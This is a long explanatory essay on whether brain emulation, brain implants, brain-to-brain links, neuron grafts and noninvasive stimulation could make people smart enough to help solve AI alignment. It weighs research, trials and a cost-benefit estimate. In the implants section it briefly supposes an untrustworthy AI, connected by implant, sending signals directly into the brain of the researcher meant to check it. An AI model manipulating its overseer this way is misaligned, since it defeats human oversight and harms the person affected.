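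A wiring map would mostly show what the cortex had learned. Like the weights of a trained AI, it would give only indirect information about the learning method. The cortex also has much the same structure throughout, so Byrnes thinks existing studies, including a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, have already shown most of what its wiring can reveal.

The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each doing its own job. Byrnes estimates that scientists characterise about ten more each year, and at that rate they would need several hundred years to finish. A map would help them choose which groups to study, though it would not explain any of them. If scientists worked out how the brain produces compassion, AI developers might be able to build something similar.

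In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne make the same case for funding. They argue that existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, and that current training methods shape what an AI does without necessarily changing its hidden goals. They hope maps of those structures would help developers design better reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour during training.

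This is the strongest reply to Benson-Tilsen because it identifies a kind of knowledge that should help alignment more than it helps AI companies. But it is an argument for wiring maps, not uploads. In the comments on the 2026 essay, Byrnes agreed with its main point, that a project able to produce a real human upload would produce dangerous capabilities first. He made a similar point in 2023, when he expected brain-like AI to arrive before uploads. He hoped that if complete human wiring maps already existed, the timing might be close, and very good secrecy might give uploads a few years without competition from brain-like AI.

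Brain maps are also arriving more slowly than Byrnes had hoped. In 2023 he thought it "not crazy" to hope for a map of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led the fly map replied that mapping even a mouse brain would take about a decade, and that this estimate was optimistic. Byrnes now talks about a basic human map in about 2040, or after 2050 if funding is short.

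Benson-Tilsen finds connectomics less worrying than the rest of emulation research, but he doubts that knowledge of human drives would solve much. He thinks researchers have to understand how a very intelligent mind's values survive when it changes itself in order to understand what it ultimately wants. That requires studying intelligence, so he thinks research safe enough to publish is probably too shallow to work. Byrnes considers that level of understanding unnecessary. He argues that parents can reasonably hope to pass on a good disposition even though they cannot predict or control what their grandchildren will decide.

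### Mice, chimpanzees and short-lived copies

Another commenter on the essay thought caution could remove most of the danger. A sensible project, the commenter argued, would emulate a fly, then a mouse, then a small primate, and ordinary scientists could check each emulation against the living animal. An emulated mouse would not turn into a superintelligence, however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was worried about what other people would do. While the careful team moved on to primates, a company could take the mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it.

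The same commenter said that leaks hardly matter. If governments ban advanced AI research, companies cannot use what leaks, and if they do not, the companies will build superintelligence anyway. Benson-Tilsen gave two answers. First, a ban would be hard to enforce against theoretical work, and emulation research would supply the theory that the ban was meant to hold back. Second, people want uploads because they expect an uploaded person to do things that AI cannot yet do, so the project must eventually put those abilities into a computer, where others can copy them. If AI already has those abilities, there is nothing dangerous to leak, but there is also less need for the upload.

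The dilemma doesn't cover the case where an upload is valuable for its motives rather than its abilities. If AI were very capable but nobody trusted it, an equally capable uploaded person could still be useful, and a leaked piece of cortex would add little to the danger. But the dangerous AI would already exist, so the upload would help only if something stopped developers from using that AI.

Commenters also asked whether an emulation has to stay faithful to the original for long to be useful. If it went wrong after a limited time, thousands of fresh copies could each work for that long, write notes and hand the problem on. One commenter gave this method more than a 20 per cent chance of saving the world within five years if each copy lasted six months. Benson-Tilsen agreed that six months might be enough, and guessed that a month probably would be. He thought five or ten hours just about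 plausible, but was quite sceptical of half an hour, because each copy would run out of time before it understood the problem.

Without emulating anyone, researchers could learn something about how long an emulation needs to last. Benson-Tilsen suggests asking scientists about a discovery that took them six months. If they had handed their best notes to colleagues after three months, could the colleagues have finished in another four and a half? Laboratories could also run the handover as an experiment.

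### Would anyone need an upload?

The 2026 memo objects to uploading for a different reason. Its author thinks the research would do little good, though also little harm. The author wrote the main text with help from the AI model Claude, which also wrote most of the appendices.

Much of the objection is about timing. The memo estimates that human emulation is decades away unless advanced AI speeds up the science, so the AI would almost certainly come first. Even with AI's help, the laboratory work and scanning would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and the author thinks more than a year is more likely.

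By that time an upload would have to compete with the AI that helped create it. The 20,000 chips needed to run one person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The author therefore thinks that only tasks that specifically require a human would justify an upload.

The memo also disputes the most obvious argument for uploads, that they would be more trustworthy than AI. People can examine the inside of a language model far more easily than the inside of a person, and will have spent far more effort on testing it. An upload with slightly wrong chemistry might be "effectively drunk or insane", and even a perfect one would be living in circumstances no human has ever faced.

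The comparison is less one-sided than the memo suggests. An upload would also be software, so its operators could read every simulated neuron, although they would have less practice interpreting these than interpreting the internals of AI systems. People also have long experience judging each other's character. The memo's argument is more convincing for the first uploads than for later, well-tested ones.

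The memo also argues that nobody probably needs an upload as a specimen of human values, because language models have already learned a great deal about values from human writing and scientists can interview living people. A reviewer of Byrnes's post saw more use for one, suggesting that an AI could study an emulation to infer what humans want. The memo's answer helps only if the difficulty is finding out what people value, rather than making an AI care about it.

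### The estimate of 0.3 basis points

The memo ends with a calculation of what money spent now would achieve. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and the author estimates that investment in emulation reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. The calculation is for $100 million spent before advanced AI arrives:

1. The money brings emulation forward by about 0.3 months. If advanced AI is five years away, for example, the memo expects all emulation research until then to save about one month, and credits the investment with 30 per cent of that.
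2. An earlier date matters only if AI development has stopped under an international moratorium, and only if the moratorium would have collapsed during the time saved. If it has a chance *h* of collapsing each month and emulation takes *T* months, saving Δ months helps with probability of about *h*Δe^(−*hT*). This is highest when *h* is 1/*T*. With Δ at 0.3 and *T* at 12, it comes to 0.9 per cent. The author lowers it to 0.3 per cent, because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.
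3. There is a 10 per cent chance that emulations are useful in principle, and then a 10 per cent chance that the world agrees on a moratorium. Together these make 1 per cent.
4. In that case, having emulations in time lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1,000 basis points, or ten percentage points.

Multiplying 0.003 by 0.01 by 1,000 gives 0.03 basis points for $100 million, or 0.3 per billion. The memo estimates that returns fall quickly as the investment grows, from 1.5 basis points per billion for the first $10 million to 0.05 for an investment of $1 billion.

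The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs in the last two steps are guesses, and an AI-risk pessimist would choose different ones. Someone who gave emulations a 50 per cent chance of being useful, and thought they would lower the risk by 50 percentage points, would get a result 25 times larger without being any more hopeful about a moratorium.

The twelve-month figure in step 2 is based on the assumption that the moratorium begins after AI is advanced enough to do most of the science. MIRI wants development to stop before that, which would leave the work to human scientists. If they needed twenty years and $100 million saved them one year, the highest possible value in step 2 would double from 0.9 to 1.8 per cent, but the pause would have to last for decades.

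The calculation also leaves out the harm that worries Benson-Tilsen. One of the memo's appendices estimates that the same $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, which the author treats as too little to matter. But if each extra year before advanced AI lowered the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, losing a day would raise the risk by about 0.27 basis points, nine times the benefit that the memo calculates. On the memo's figures, the investment does net harm if a year's delay lowers the risk by more than about 0.11 percentage points. With the pessimist's inputs, that threshold rises to about 2.7 percentage points. The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that emulation is a poor investment for someone who shares the author's expectations, but it cannot show that the research is harmless.

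### Disputes about brains and disputes about AI

Scientists could settle some of these disagreements by studying brains. Byrnes's defence of connectomics depends on whether wiring maps reveal how the cortex learns, and laboratories can already test this on maps of small pieces of cortex. His view becomes more likely if nobody extracts a useful learning rule from them. Whether an upload would keep its values depends on how many of the brain's processes its motives require. Once there are emulated mice that learn, researchers could investigate this by removing one process at a time and checking whether the mice still care for their young.

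Much of the argument depends on how long the world has before powerful AI and whether a pause would hold, which no experiment on brains will show. Benson-Tilsen thinks such AI is more likely than not to be over twenty years away, and assumes that no one agrees with him. Because he thinks there is so much time to lose, he would not shorten a thirty-year pause by two years for a 0.1 per cent better chance of solving alignment. Byrnes puts the chance of having more than twenty years at a little under half. He thinks it extremely unlikely that the world will stop AI-related research everywhere, so he accepts a small risk of speeding AI up in exchange for knowledge that alignment researchers will need whenever it comes. The memo predicts powerful AI within five to ten years, and on that forecast a human upload arrives too late to help unless someone has already stopped the race to build AI.

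## Could brain implants or added brain tissue make a healthy person think better?

Unlike an upload, a researcher with an implant or a graft would still think with their own brain. The four main proposals for raising intelligence with implants or grafts are linking a brain to a computer, linking distant areas of one brain, linking two people's brains, and adding neurons grown in a laboratory.

Almost everyone who has had electrodes implanted in their brain has had a serious illness or injury. An exception is the neurologist Phil Kennedy, who in 2014 paid a surgeon in Belize to implant electrodes in his healthy brain so he could record his own speech signals. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons removed most of the hardware a few months later because the wound would not close.

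### How an implant reads and writes

When a neuron fires, the voltage just outside it changes by about a ten-thousandth of a volt for about a millisecond. An electrode has to be within roughly a tenth of a millimetre to detect this change clearly. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first implant from Elon Musk's company, Neuralink, in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which directs movement.

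The software then has to learn what the firing means. The person watches a cursor and imagines moving it, while the computer counts how often each electrode detects a signal. If *r*₁ is the firing rate at the first electrode, *r*₂ the rate at the second, and so on, a simple decoder estimates the intended velocity *v* as

*v* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

The computer picks the weights *w* that bring *v* closest to the cursor's actual movement. This requires no theory of how the brain plans a movement, because the cursor's actual movement during practice provides the right answer. Nobody could train a decoder this way to improve someone's reasoning about alignment, because nobody has the right answers to train it on.

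An implant writes a signal by sending a small pulse of current through an electrode, which makes the neurons around the tip fire. UChicago Medicine's *Fine-tuned brain-computer interface makes prosthetic limbs feel more real* describes using these pulses to produce sensations of touch that stayed in the same place over long periods. The method is crude because a pulse sets off many neighbouring neurons at once, whereas a natural signal reaches particular cells at particular times. Some implants both read and write signals. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a stroke patient whose implant, made by the German company CorTec, stimulated the brain to help movement recover and also let the patient control a computer.

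### What the 2026 trials are for

Neuralink has put implants into more than 30 people. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it to start LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implanted brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a regulator relies on to decide whether to approve a product. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has approved the trial but not the device, and that Neuralink has not said how many people will take part. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible.

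These brain implant trials try to restore lost abilities. The surgeon leading Neuralink's British study, which has seven participants, describes its aim as "restoring this capability" to use technology (UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*). The most impressive results are in speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casey Harrell has used an implant every day for two years and works full time without researchers present. Paradromics, a Texas company, announced in September 2026 that its first long-term participant had chosen her own words and talked to her grandchildren on the phone.

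*Not prosthetics*, a LessWrong essay on using implants for enhancement, gives approximate channel counts for the main companies. A channel is a separate stream of signals.

| Company | Channels | Where the electrodes sit | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchron | 16 | Inside a blood vessel | Computer control |
| Blackrock Neurotech | 128 | Stiff array in the cortex | Movement and speech |
| Neuralink | 1,000 | Flexible threads in the cortex | Cursor control, later speech and limbs |
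| Paradromics | 1,600 | In the cortex | Speech |
| Precision Neuroscience | 4,000 | On the brain's surface | Control of prosthetics |

A few hundred channels are enough for speech. Harrell's implant has 256 electrodes on four small Blackrock arrays. According to the essay, such arrays are too rigid for long-term use, but his have now worked for more than two years.

A healthy person would gain very little from any of these devices. On a screen with about 1,000 squares, each correct click conveys about 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second, or about 48 correct clicks a minute, and that its own engineers scored about 10 bits per second with a mouse. Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second in *Platform*, a figure it obtained by playing tones to sheep and decoding what they heard. That would be more than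 five times as fast as speech, which carries about 39 bits per second in most languages, but few alignment researchers are held back by how fast they can talk.

The risks are also harder to justify for someone who is well. Within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, up to 85 per cent of the threads had pulled back from his brain, according to MDLinx's *New neuro tech lets patients type, talk, and game*. Engineers had to rewrite the software to make up for part of the loss. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) found that studies of implants are small, sometimes count the same patients twice and often lack long-term follow-up. The review advises against treating any type of implant as generally safe.

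### Companies that want to enhance people

Some of the companies hope to go beyond medicine. Axios' *The tricky business of improving human brains* (2019) described Musk's ultimate goal for Neuralink as improving on humans so that AI would not leave people behind. In its October 2026 announcement about recruiting patients across the United States, Paradromics looked forward to implants that "extend human intelligence through AI and advanced computing". Its list of future targets includes attention and cognition, but as therapies for cognitive and psychiatric conditions.

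Merge Labs, whose co-founders include Sam Altman of OpenAI, is the most explicit about its aim to enhance human ability. It raised $252 million in January 2026, at least sixty times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside for its enhancement round that year. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) groups it with investors who expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, or even compelled, to augment their brains. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Merge's long-term mission as joining biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience".

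Merge wants to avoid putting electrodes into the brain. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, Merge's first plan is to read neurons with ultrasound, which reaches several centimetres into the brain and resolves details about 100 microns across. A cube of human cortex that size contains around 30 neurons, so the company also wants to add proteins that would make each neuron's activity easier to detect. That would probably need gene therapy, but no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for an adult could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. One founder expects the work to take many years. Like its rivals, Merge will begin with patients.

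### Linking a brain to a computer

Benson-Tilsen's basic objection to linking brains to computers is that nobody knows what code would help a mind think. In *Prosthetic connectivity*, written as tsvibt (2022), he considered what a computer could usefully do. It could take commands directly from the brain, which would save typing. It could also send the brain a compass bearing or an infrared image, but goggles can show those too, and he thought the difference was "very very not worth the cost of brain surgery".

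He found a few ideas more interesting. Eyes receive roughly three colour values at each point of a flat image, and an implant might supply ten. A machine-learning model could predict what a group of neurons would do over the next few seconds and send the prediction back, which might work like a more powerful cerebellum. He did not know whether any of these would make a person better at solving hard problems.

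The best example of a code that seems to help is one for memory, which researchers copied from the brain. In 2018 Robert Hampson, Dong Song and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients whose doctors had already placed electrodes in the hippocampus, an area essential for forming memories, to find the source of their seizures. The patients looked at an image and later picked it out from several others. The team modelled how firing in one part of the hippocampus led to firing in the next part when a patient remembered correctly. They then used each patient's own model to stimulate the second part while the patient looked at a new image. Memory performance improved by about 37 per cent over baseline after a short delay and 35 per cent after a longer one.

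A simpler method was less reliable. In 2024 the same group tested fixed stimulation patterns meant to help 14 patients remember particular kinds of image. Memory changed noticeably in about 22 per cent of cases, sometimes for the worse. This rose to nearly 40 per cent when the group stimulated both sides of the brain in patients whose memory was already poor.

Timing and location seem to matter a lot. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) trained a program to recognise when each of 25 epilepsy patients was about to fail to store a word, and stimulated the side of the temporal lobe only at those moments. Recall rose by 15 per cent. Two years earlier, Joshua Jacobs and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring area in 49 patients without such timing, and memory got worse. Nautilus' *The Implant That Can Control Your Brain* describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Shaun Patel,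 who improved patients' learning by stimulating the caudate nucleus, near the centre of the brain, but only with precisely timed pulses.

At least one implant has improved something closer to thinking. In a 2023 study by Nicholas Schiff and colleagues, five people with lasting problems after brain injuries had electrodes implanted in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. They became about 32 per cent faster on average at a test that involves switching between numbers and letters.

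These results show that electrical signals can improve mental performance as well as movement. But epilepsy and brain injuries often damage memory and attention, so part of the gain may come from correcting a fault that healthy people don't have. Remembering more pictures would also do little for alignment research. The experiments are better evidence that copying a brain's own signals works than that it could make someone much more intelligent.

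### Adding wires inside one brain

Benson-Tilsen would rather connect distant areas of the same brain. Electrodes would detect firing in one area, and wires would carry the signal to electrodes that excite neurons in another. Nobody would have to write software to make the links useful, because neurons already organise themselves when they have something to connect to. Surgeons would switch on a few links at a time, so the brain could adapt and any problems would show up while they were small.

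He thinks this might raise intelligence because white matter already fills about half the human brain. Its long fibres, or axons, take up so much room that the brain could not have evolved many more. Metal wires are probably thinner and faster, so they could add links that a natural brain has no space for.

The argument is weaker than it appears, because large brains need proportionally more wiring to stay connected. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared 59 mammal species in 2000 and found that the volume of white matter grows as the volume of grey matter (which contains the neurons' cell bodies) raised to the power of 1.23. A brain with 1,000 times as much grey matter therefore has about 4,900 times as much white matter. Humans are close to this trend, so although our white matter shows that long connections are worth the large amount of tissue they take up, it does not show that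 our ancestors evolved extra wiring to think better.

Experiments on animals suggest that the brain responds to artificial links. In 2006 Andrew Jackson, Jaideep Mavoori and Eberhard Fetz connected two sites in the motor cortex of healthy monkeys, so that firing at the first triggered a pulse at the second. After a day or two, stimulating the first site produced movements more like those produced by the second, and the change lasted more than a week. David Guggenmos and colleagues (2013) used a similar link to bypass damage in rats' brains, and within two weeks the rats could reach for food almost as well as before the injury. Neither experiment tested whether an extra link could make an animal more intelligent.

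Estimates of how many connections a person would need also differ. Benson-Tilsen estimates that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. *Not prosthetics* puts the number for enhancement at a few hundred million. The LessWrong commenter who rated implants more highly than Benson-Tilsen did argued that about six implants with 1,000 to 10,000 connections each would be enough. The commenter cited Burke Rosen and Eric Halgren's estimate that a typical pair of cortical areas shares only about 6,200 axons if both are in the same hemisphere, and about 1,300 if they are in opposite hemispheres.

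The estimates differ partly because people have different goals. The main bundle between the hemispheres contains over 200 million axons, so a million new links would add only about half a per cent, which is small if the aim is better communication across the whole brain. But several thousand links could double the connection between two particular areas. Benson-Tilsen himself has suggested adding perhaps tens of thousands of links between areas that have almost none. For example, the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and reasoning, could send signals to the visual cortex, so that a person might learn to "see" patterns in their own thinking. This might help researchers notice when they were rationalising, but nobody has tried it.

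Electrodes kill neurons, which limits how far implants can be scaled up. Benson-Tilsen's "butcher number" is the number of neurons an electrode kills for each one it records, and he says it is currently above one. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. If each new connection killed 16 neurons, a million connections would destroy 0.1 per cent of these, and 300 million would destroy 30 per cent.

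Heat also limits how many channels an implant can have. The amplifiers on a chip that Neuralink described in 2019 used about 5 microwatts per channel. At that rate, a million channels would need 5 watts, a quarter of what the whole brain uses, and 300 million would need 1,500 watts. *Not prosthetics* predicts that such an implant would need fibre-optic cables, an external power supply and probably a pump to carry cooling fluid from the skull to a radiator. It says the FDA probably wouldn't allow this, because the implant wouldn't treat a medical condition.

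Electrodes are also poor substitutes for synapses. Natural connections can inhibit a neuron as well as excite it, and the receiving neuron often sends back signals that help the connection learn. Implanted living neurons might do these things better than metal. proto.life's *The Next Brain Implant is a Real Live Wire* (2018) describes how a team led by the researcher Cullen grew neurons with long axons from stem cells and made them sensitive to light, so that an LED could activate them. The axons could form ordinary synapses with the brain. The implant company Science Corporation is developing a device with about 1,000 channels that works on a similar principle.

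### Linking two people's brains

A link between two people would put thousands of electrodes into each brain. The two people could exchange signals faster than they can talk, without having to find words, and perhaps share impressions that neither could put into words. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this would take about a hundredth as many connections as rewiring a single brain, because each person can already think well alone. He isn't sure it would help with difficult philosophical problems much more than conversation does.

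Experiments so far have sent very little information between brains. In 2013 Miguel Pais-Vieira, Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues recorded from one rat's brain as it chose between two levers, then sent pulses into a second rat's brain to indicate the choice. The second rat picked the matching lever 60 to 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. At 65 per cent accuracy, each choice conveys about 0.07 bits. Two years later the group connected the brains of up to four rats and used their combined activity to classify and store simple signals. The networks did as well as single rats or better.

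Human experiments have used devices outside the skull. In a 2019 study called BrainNet, five groups of three people played a game like Tetris. Two people could see whether a falling block needed turning, and signalled yes or no by looking at one of two flashing lights, which changed their brain waves. For a yes, a magnetic pulse made the third person see a flash. This person could not see the line the block had to fill, but made the right decision 81 per cent of the time. That is about 0.3 bits per decision, and saying "yes" aloud would have been faster and more accurate.

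Better hardware could raise these rates enormously, but it wouldn't supply a shared code, which the experimenters chose in every case. A mathematician's neurons have no known counterparts in a colleague's brain, so the signals would probably be meaningless at first, and the two would have to learn each other's code as they would a new language. Nobody knows how long this would take for abstract ideas, or whether adults could do it.

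### Adding neurons from a laboratory

Neurons kept in a dish and wired to a brain would not have to fit inside the skull, as transplanted neurons do. Benson-Tilsen cites DishBrain, a 2022 experiment by Brett Kagan and colleagues, as a reason not to rule this out. Kagan's team grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip and connected them to the video game Pong. The neurons received a predictable signal when they hit the ball and noise when they missed. Rallies became longer within five minutes, though the neurons still played badly.

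The commenter who favoured small implants thought animals would be a cheaper source of tissue, and proposed connecting a human volunteer to young pigs with some human genes for brain development. This might provide 10,000 times as much brain tissue per dollar as growing it in a dish. Benson-Tilsen thought the proposal could be seriously immoral, especially if the pigs' brains took on human patterns of thought. He also doubted that lower-quality tissue would help much through a narrow connection.

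Brain tissue transplanted into animals has produced better results than tissue kept in dishes. In 2022 Omer Revah, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues put human cortical organoids, small balls of developing brain tissue grown from stem cells, into newborn rats. The tissue grew to cover about a third of one side of the brain, and some of its neurons fired when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The team also made the human neurons sensitive to light and gave the rats water if they licked a spout when a blue light activated the graft. The rats learned to do this in about 15 days, so the graft could influence their behavior. But they showed no clear improvement on standard memory tests.

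Those rats were only a few days old when they received the tissue, and their brains were still forming connections. In 2023, a group at the University of Pennsylvania put organoids into the damaged visual cortex of adult rats, and within three months some of the human neurons responded to flashing lights. That is encouraging for repairing injuries, but it is much less clear that an undamaged adult brain could make good use of new tissue.

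In 2013 Xiaoning Han, Steven Goldman, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues grafted human cells into the brains of healthy newborn mice. The cells were of a type that develops into glia, which support neurons and affect how they signal. As adults, these mice learned mazes and other tasks faster than mice with grafts of mouse cells. Human glia are much larger and more complex than mouse glia, but people already have them, so the result doesn't suggest an obvious way to improve a human brain.

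Benson-Tilsen envisions adding more than 100 million neurons, about 0.6 per cent of the number in the human cortex. Brain volume has a standard deviation of about 10 per cent and correlates with IQ at about 0.3. If every new neuron worked as well as an existing one, and the whole correlation were causal, the gain would be about 0.02 SD, or a third of an IQ point. On the same assumptions, a gain of 2.5 SD would need a brain more than 80 per cent larger, which would not fit in the skull. A well-placed graft might do better than this average, but nobody knows where to put one.

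### Why some people are more hopeful

The commenter gave a good reason not to infer too much from today's modest results. Surgeons place implants in areas that handle movement, speech and sensation because those areas are well understood and patients need help with those functions. They have not connected the areas most involved in mathematics or imagination to a computer designed to assist those areas. The commenter would try this with many small models, each imitating a column of cortex. He or she thought that greatly expanding the 5 per cent or so of the brain most relevant to a skill might be enough to improve that skill.

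Benson-Tilsen replied that his doubts had never been based on the weakness of current trials. He could think of many enjoyable uses for a good implant, but he still had not seen a convincing case that any program would make a person much better at philosophical problems.

Researchers could test part of this disagreement without operating on anyone new. Some epilepsy patients already have 10 to 15 implants spread across the brain while doctors look for the source of their seizures. Volunteers among them could try unfamiliar reasoning problems while a computer switched an artificial link on and off at random, without telling them when it was on. Each patient would serve as their own comparison, so a small group might be enough. A positive result would still need repeating in people without epilepsy, but it would be the first direct evidence that an implant can improve reasoning in this way.

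### Would the added hardware be a dangerous AI?

Another LessWrong commenter objected that an implant powerful enough to help would defeat its own purpose. The commenter argued that if connecting a brain to a computer made someone vastly more intelligent, the computer must be doing much of the thinking. A company could then build the superintelligence the pessimists fear by leaving out the person and enlarging the computer.

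*Research direction be the AGI you want to see in the world* proposes a possible way around this. Electrodes would connect a brain to an artificial neural network, which would learn to predict the brain's activity and write its predictions back. The network might gradually become an extension of the person, and eventually an upload, without anyone first having the technology to build a general AI. The proposal is highly speculative by its own description.

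That reply works best for a small network. A program that predicts the activity of one patch of cortex may be useless without the rest of the brain, just as the memory prosthesis cannot remember anything by itself. But a network that took over more of a researcher's thinking would become a partial brain emulation, which Benson-Tilsen expects AI companies to copy and enlarge. Detailed recordings from thousands of implants could also help those companies, and OpenAI has agreed to work with Merge Labs on scientific models.

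The objection is much weaker against the other three proposals. A wire between two areas of a brain, or a cable between two people, contains no intelligence for anyone to extract. Grafted neurons do think, in a sense, but nobody can copy them onto a million chips. Benson-Tilsen prefers these proposals because they need no useful code, which also means AI developers could steal little from them.

An implant could instead connect a researcher directly to an existing AI. The researcher could get most of the benefit of a trustworthy AI through a screen and keyboard, but an implant would let an untrustworthy one send signals directly into the brain of the person who was supposed to be checking it.

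## Does stimulating the brain from outside the skull raise intelligence?

Trials of brain stimulation from outside the skull have found small gains in healthy people on tasks practised during stimulation, but little sign of higher general intelligence. The methods send electric current, magnetic pulses or ultrasound through the skull, without surgery. Electric stimulators cost as little as a few hundred dollars, and anyone who dislikes the effect can take the device off.

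### How the methods act on neurons

In electric stimulation, electrodes on the scalp pass a current of 1 to 2 milliamps through the head for 10 to 30 minutes. In 2018, Mihály Vöröslakos, György Buzsáki and colleagues found in human cadavers that skin, muscle and bone kept about three-quarters of the current out of the brain. The rest shifts a neuron's voltage by a fraction of a millivolt. A resting neuron's voltage has to rise by about 15 millivolts before it fires, so the current can only affect neurons that are already close to firing.

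Direct current flows in one direction. Alternating current reverses in time with a brain rhythm, such as gamma waves at 40 cycles a second, to synchronize neurons. Random-noise stimulation uses a current that varies unpredictably, hundreds of times a second. This noise can make a faint signal easier to detect. Suppose a neuron's voltage must rise by 15 millivolts for it to fire, and a signal raises it by only 14.9. The signal alone never makes the neuron fire. If noise adds or subtracts up to 0.2 millivolts, the neuron will sometimes fire, but only when the signal is present.

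Magnetic stimulation is much stronger. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which drives a current in the brain tissue below and makes neurons fire. A pulse over the motor cortex can make a thumb twitch. Focused ultrasound sends sound waves to a single point in the brain, where their pressure probably opens channels in neurons' membranes, though physiologists still disagree about the mechanism.

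In neurofeedback, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brain rhythm, a computer displays it as a moving bar, and the person tries to move the bar by whatever mental effort works. Unlike brain stimulation, neurofeedback puts no energy into the brain.

| Method | Smallest target | Depth | Usual fake version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric current | Several centimetres across | Mostly near the surface | Current for the first 30 seconds only |
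| Magnetic pulses | One or two centimetres across | 2–3 cm | A coil that clicks but barely stimulates |
| Focused ultrasound | About 5 mm wide and 18 mm long | Centre of the brain | A matching sound with no beam |
| Neurofeedback from the scalp | Several centimetres across | Mostly near the surface | A recording of someone else's brain |

Even the ultrasound target would contain about 7 million neurons if all of it lay in the cortex. These methods can raise or lower a region's activity, but they cannot send specific signals to specific cells, which an implant can begin to do.

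Trials need a convincing fake treatment, or sham, to rule out the effect of expectations. In *Human neuronal excitation/inhibition balance explains and predicts neurostimulation induced learning benefits*, the real current ran for 20 minutes. The sham current rose for 15 seconds and faded for 15, because people mostly feel the tingling at the start. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenter knew who was getting which current, and the volunteers filled in a questionnaire about it afterwards. Magnetic stimulation is harder to fake because each pulse feels like a tap on the scalp.

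IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, noted in 2014 that dozens of neurofeedback studies had reported better attention, memory or intelligence, but often without a placebo group. Yudkowsky's hope of using neurofeedback to stop people rationalising also depends on a computer recognising rationalising from brain waves, and nobody has a reliable set of examples to train it on.

### Memory and reasoning in healthy adults

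A single session of direct current stimulation seems to do very little. In 2015 Jared Horvath, Jason Forte and Olivia Carter pooled results from healthy adults for effects on thinking that at least two research groups had measured. None of their 59 analyses found a reliable effect. Critics replied that pooling different electrode positions could hide an effect specific to one of them. But *Boosting working memory*, a 2022 review of 43 studies, reached a similar conclusion for working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. Only two of the 16 single-session experiments published between 2017 and 2021 showed an effect.

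Repeated sessions combined with training do better. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomised trials in which healthy adults trained with either real or sham current. Real current added 0.19 SD to working memory overall. The gain was 0.42 SD on the tasks people had practised and 0.13 SD (plausible range −0.04 to 0.30) on other memory tasks. At later follow-ups the overall gain was 0.18 SD, only just distinguishable from zero.

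A gain of 0.13 SD would be about two points on the IQ scale, but these tests measured memory rather than general intelligence. Wang and colleagues judged only 1 of 40 sets of results to be at low risk of bias. They also cite a preregistered replication in which applying current over either of two brain areas did not improve visual memory.

Stimulation with alternating current has had some promising results. Lee, Lee and Kang (2023), in *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults*, combined 56 studies and found a small benefit. *The Modulation of Cognitive Performance with Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation* describes two experiments in which gamma stimulation helped people solve the hardest Raven's matrices faster, while another frequency had no reliable effect. Neubauer, Wammerl and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of transcranial alternating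 current stimulation (tACS) on fluid intelligence*, reported better scores on difficult matrices after slower theta stimulation, but they tested only 20 people. These experiments measured performance during stimulation or soon after it, so they are at most evidence of a temporary boost.

### Trials that tried to raise intelligence itself

Several larger projects set out to raise fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which is closely related to g. The University of Illinois' *Cognitive cross-training enhances learning, study finds* describes a trial of 318 healthy young adults funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The trained groups did 72 hours of training over 16 weeks, in 90-minute sessions. People who combined mental training, exercise and electric stimulation improved most on the trained tasks, but these gains did not carry over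 to tasks they had not practised.

Other trials had similar results. Sipolins (2016), in *Can high definition transcranial direct current stimulation (HD-tDCS) enhance cognitive training*, gave 129 people 20 sessions of a video game with real or sham current. Real current made people better at the game but at nothing else. Elkin-Frankston, Guarino and colleagues (2016), in *No Evidence of Improved Intelligence with Mindfulness Meditation or Brain-Training*, combined current with games or meditation for four weeks. They tested 204 people across four laboratories and found no significant change in intelligence.

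Two trials had more positive results. In *Modulating fluid intelligence performance through combined cognitive training and brain stimulation*, Brem, Almquist and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 82 people to training with one of four kinds of current, or to no contact with the laboratory. Three of the four trained groups improved significantly more than the no-contact group. But the trial had no sham group, so the gain could have come from the training or from people's expectations.

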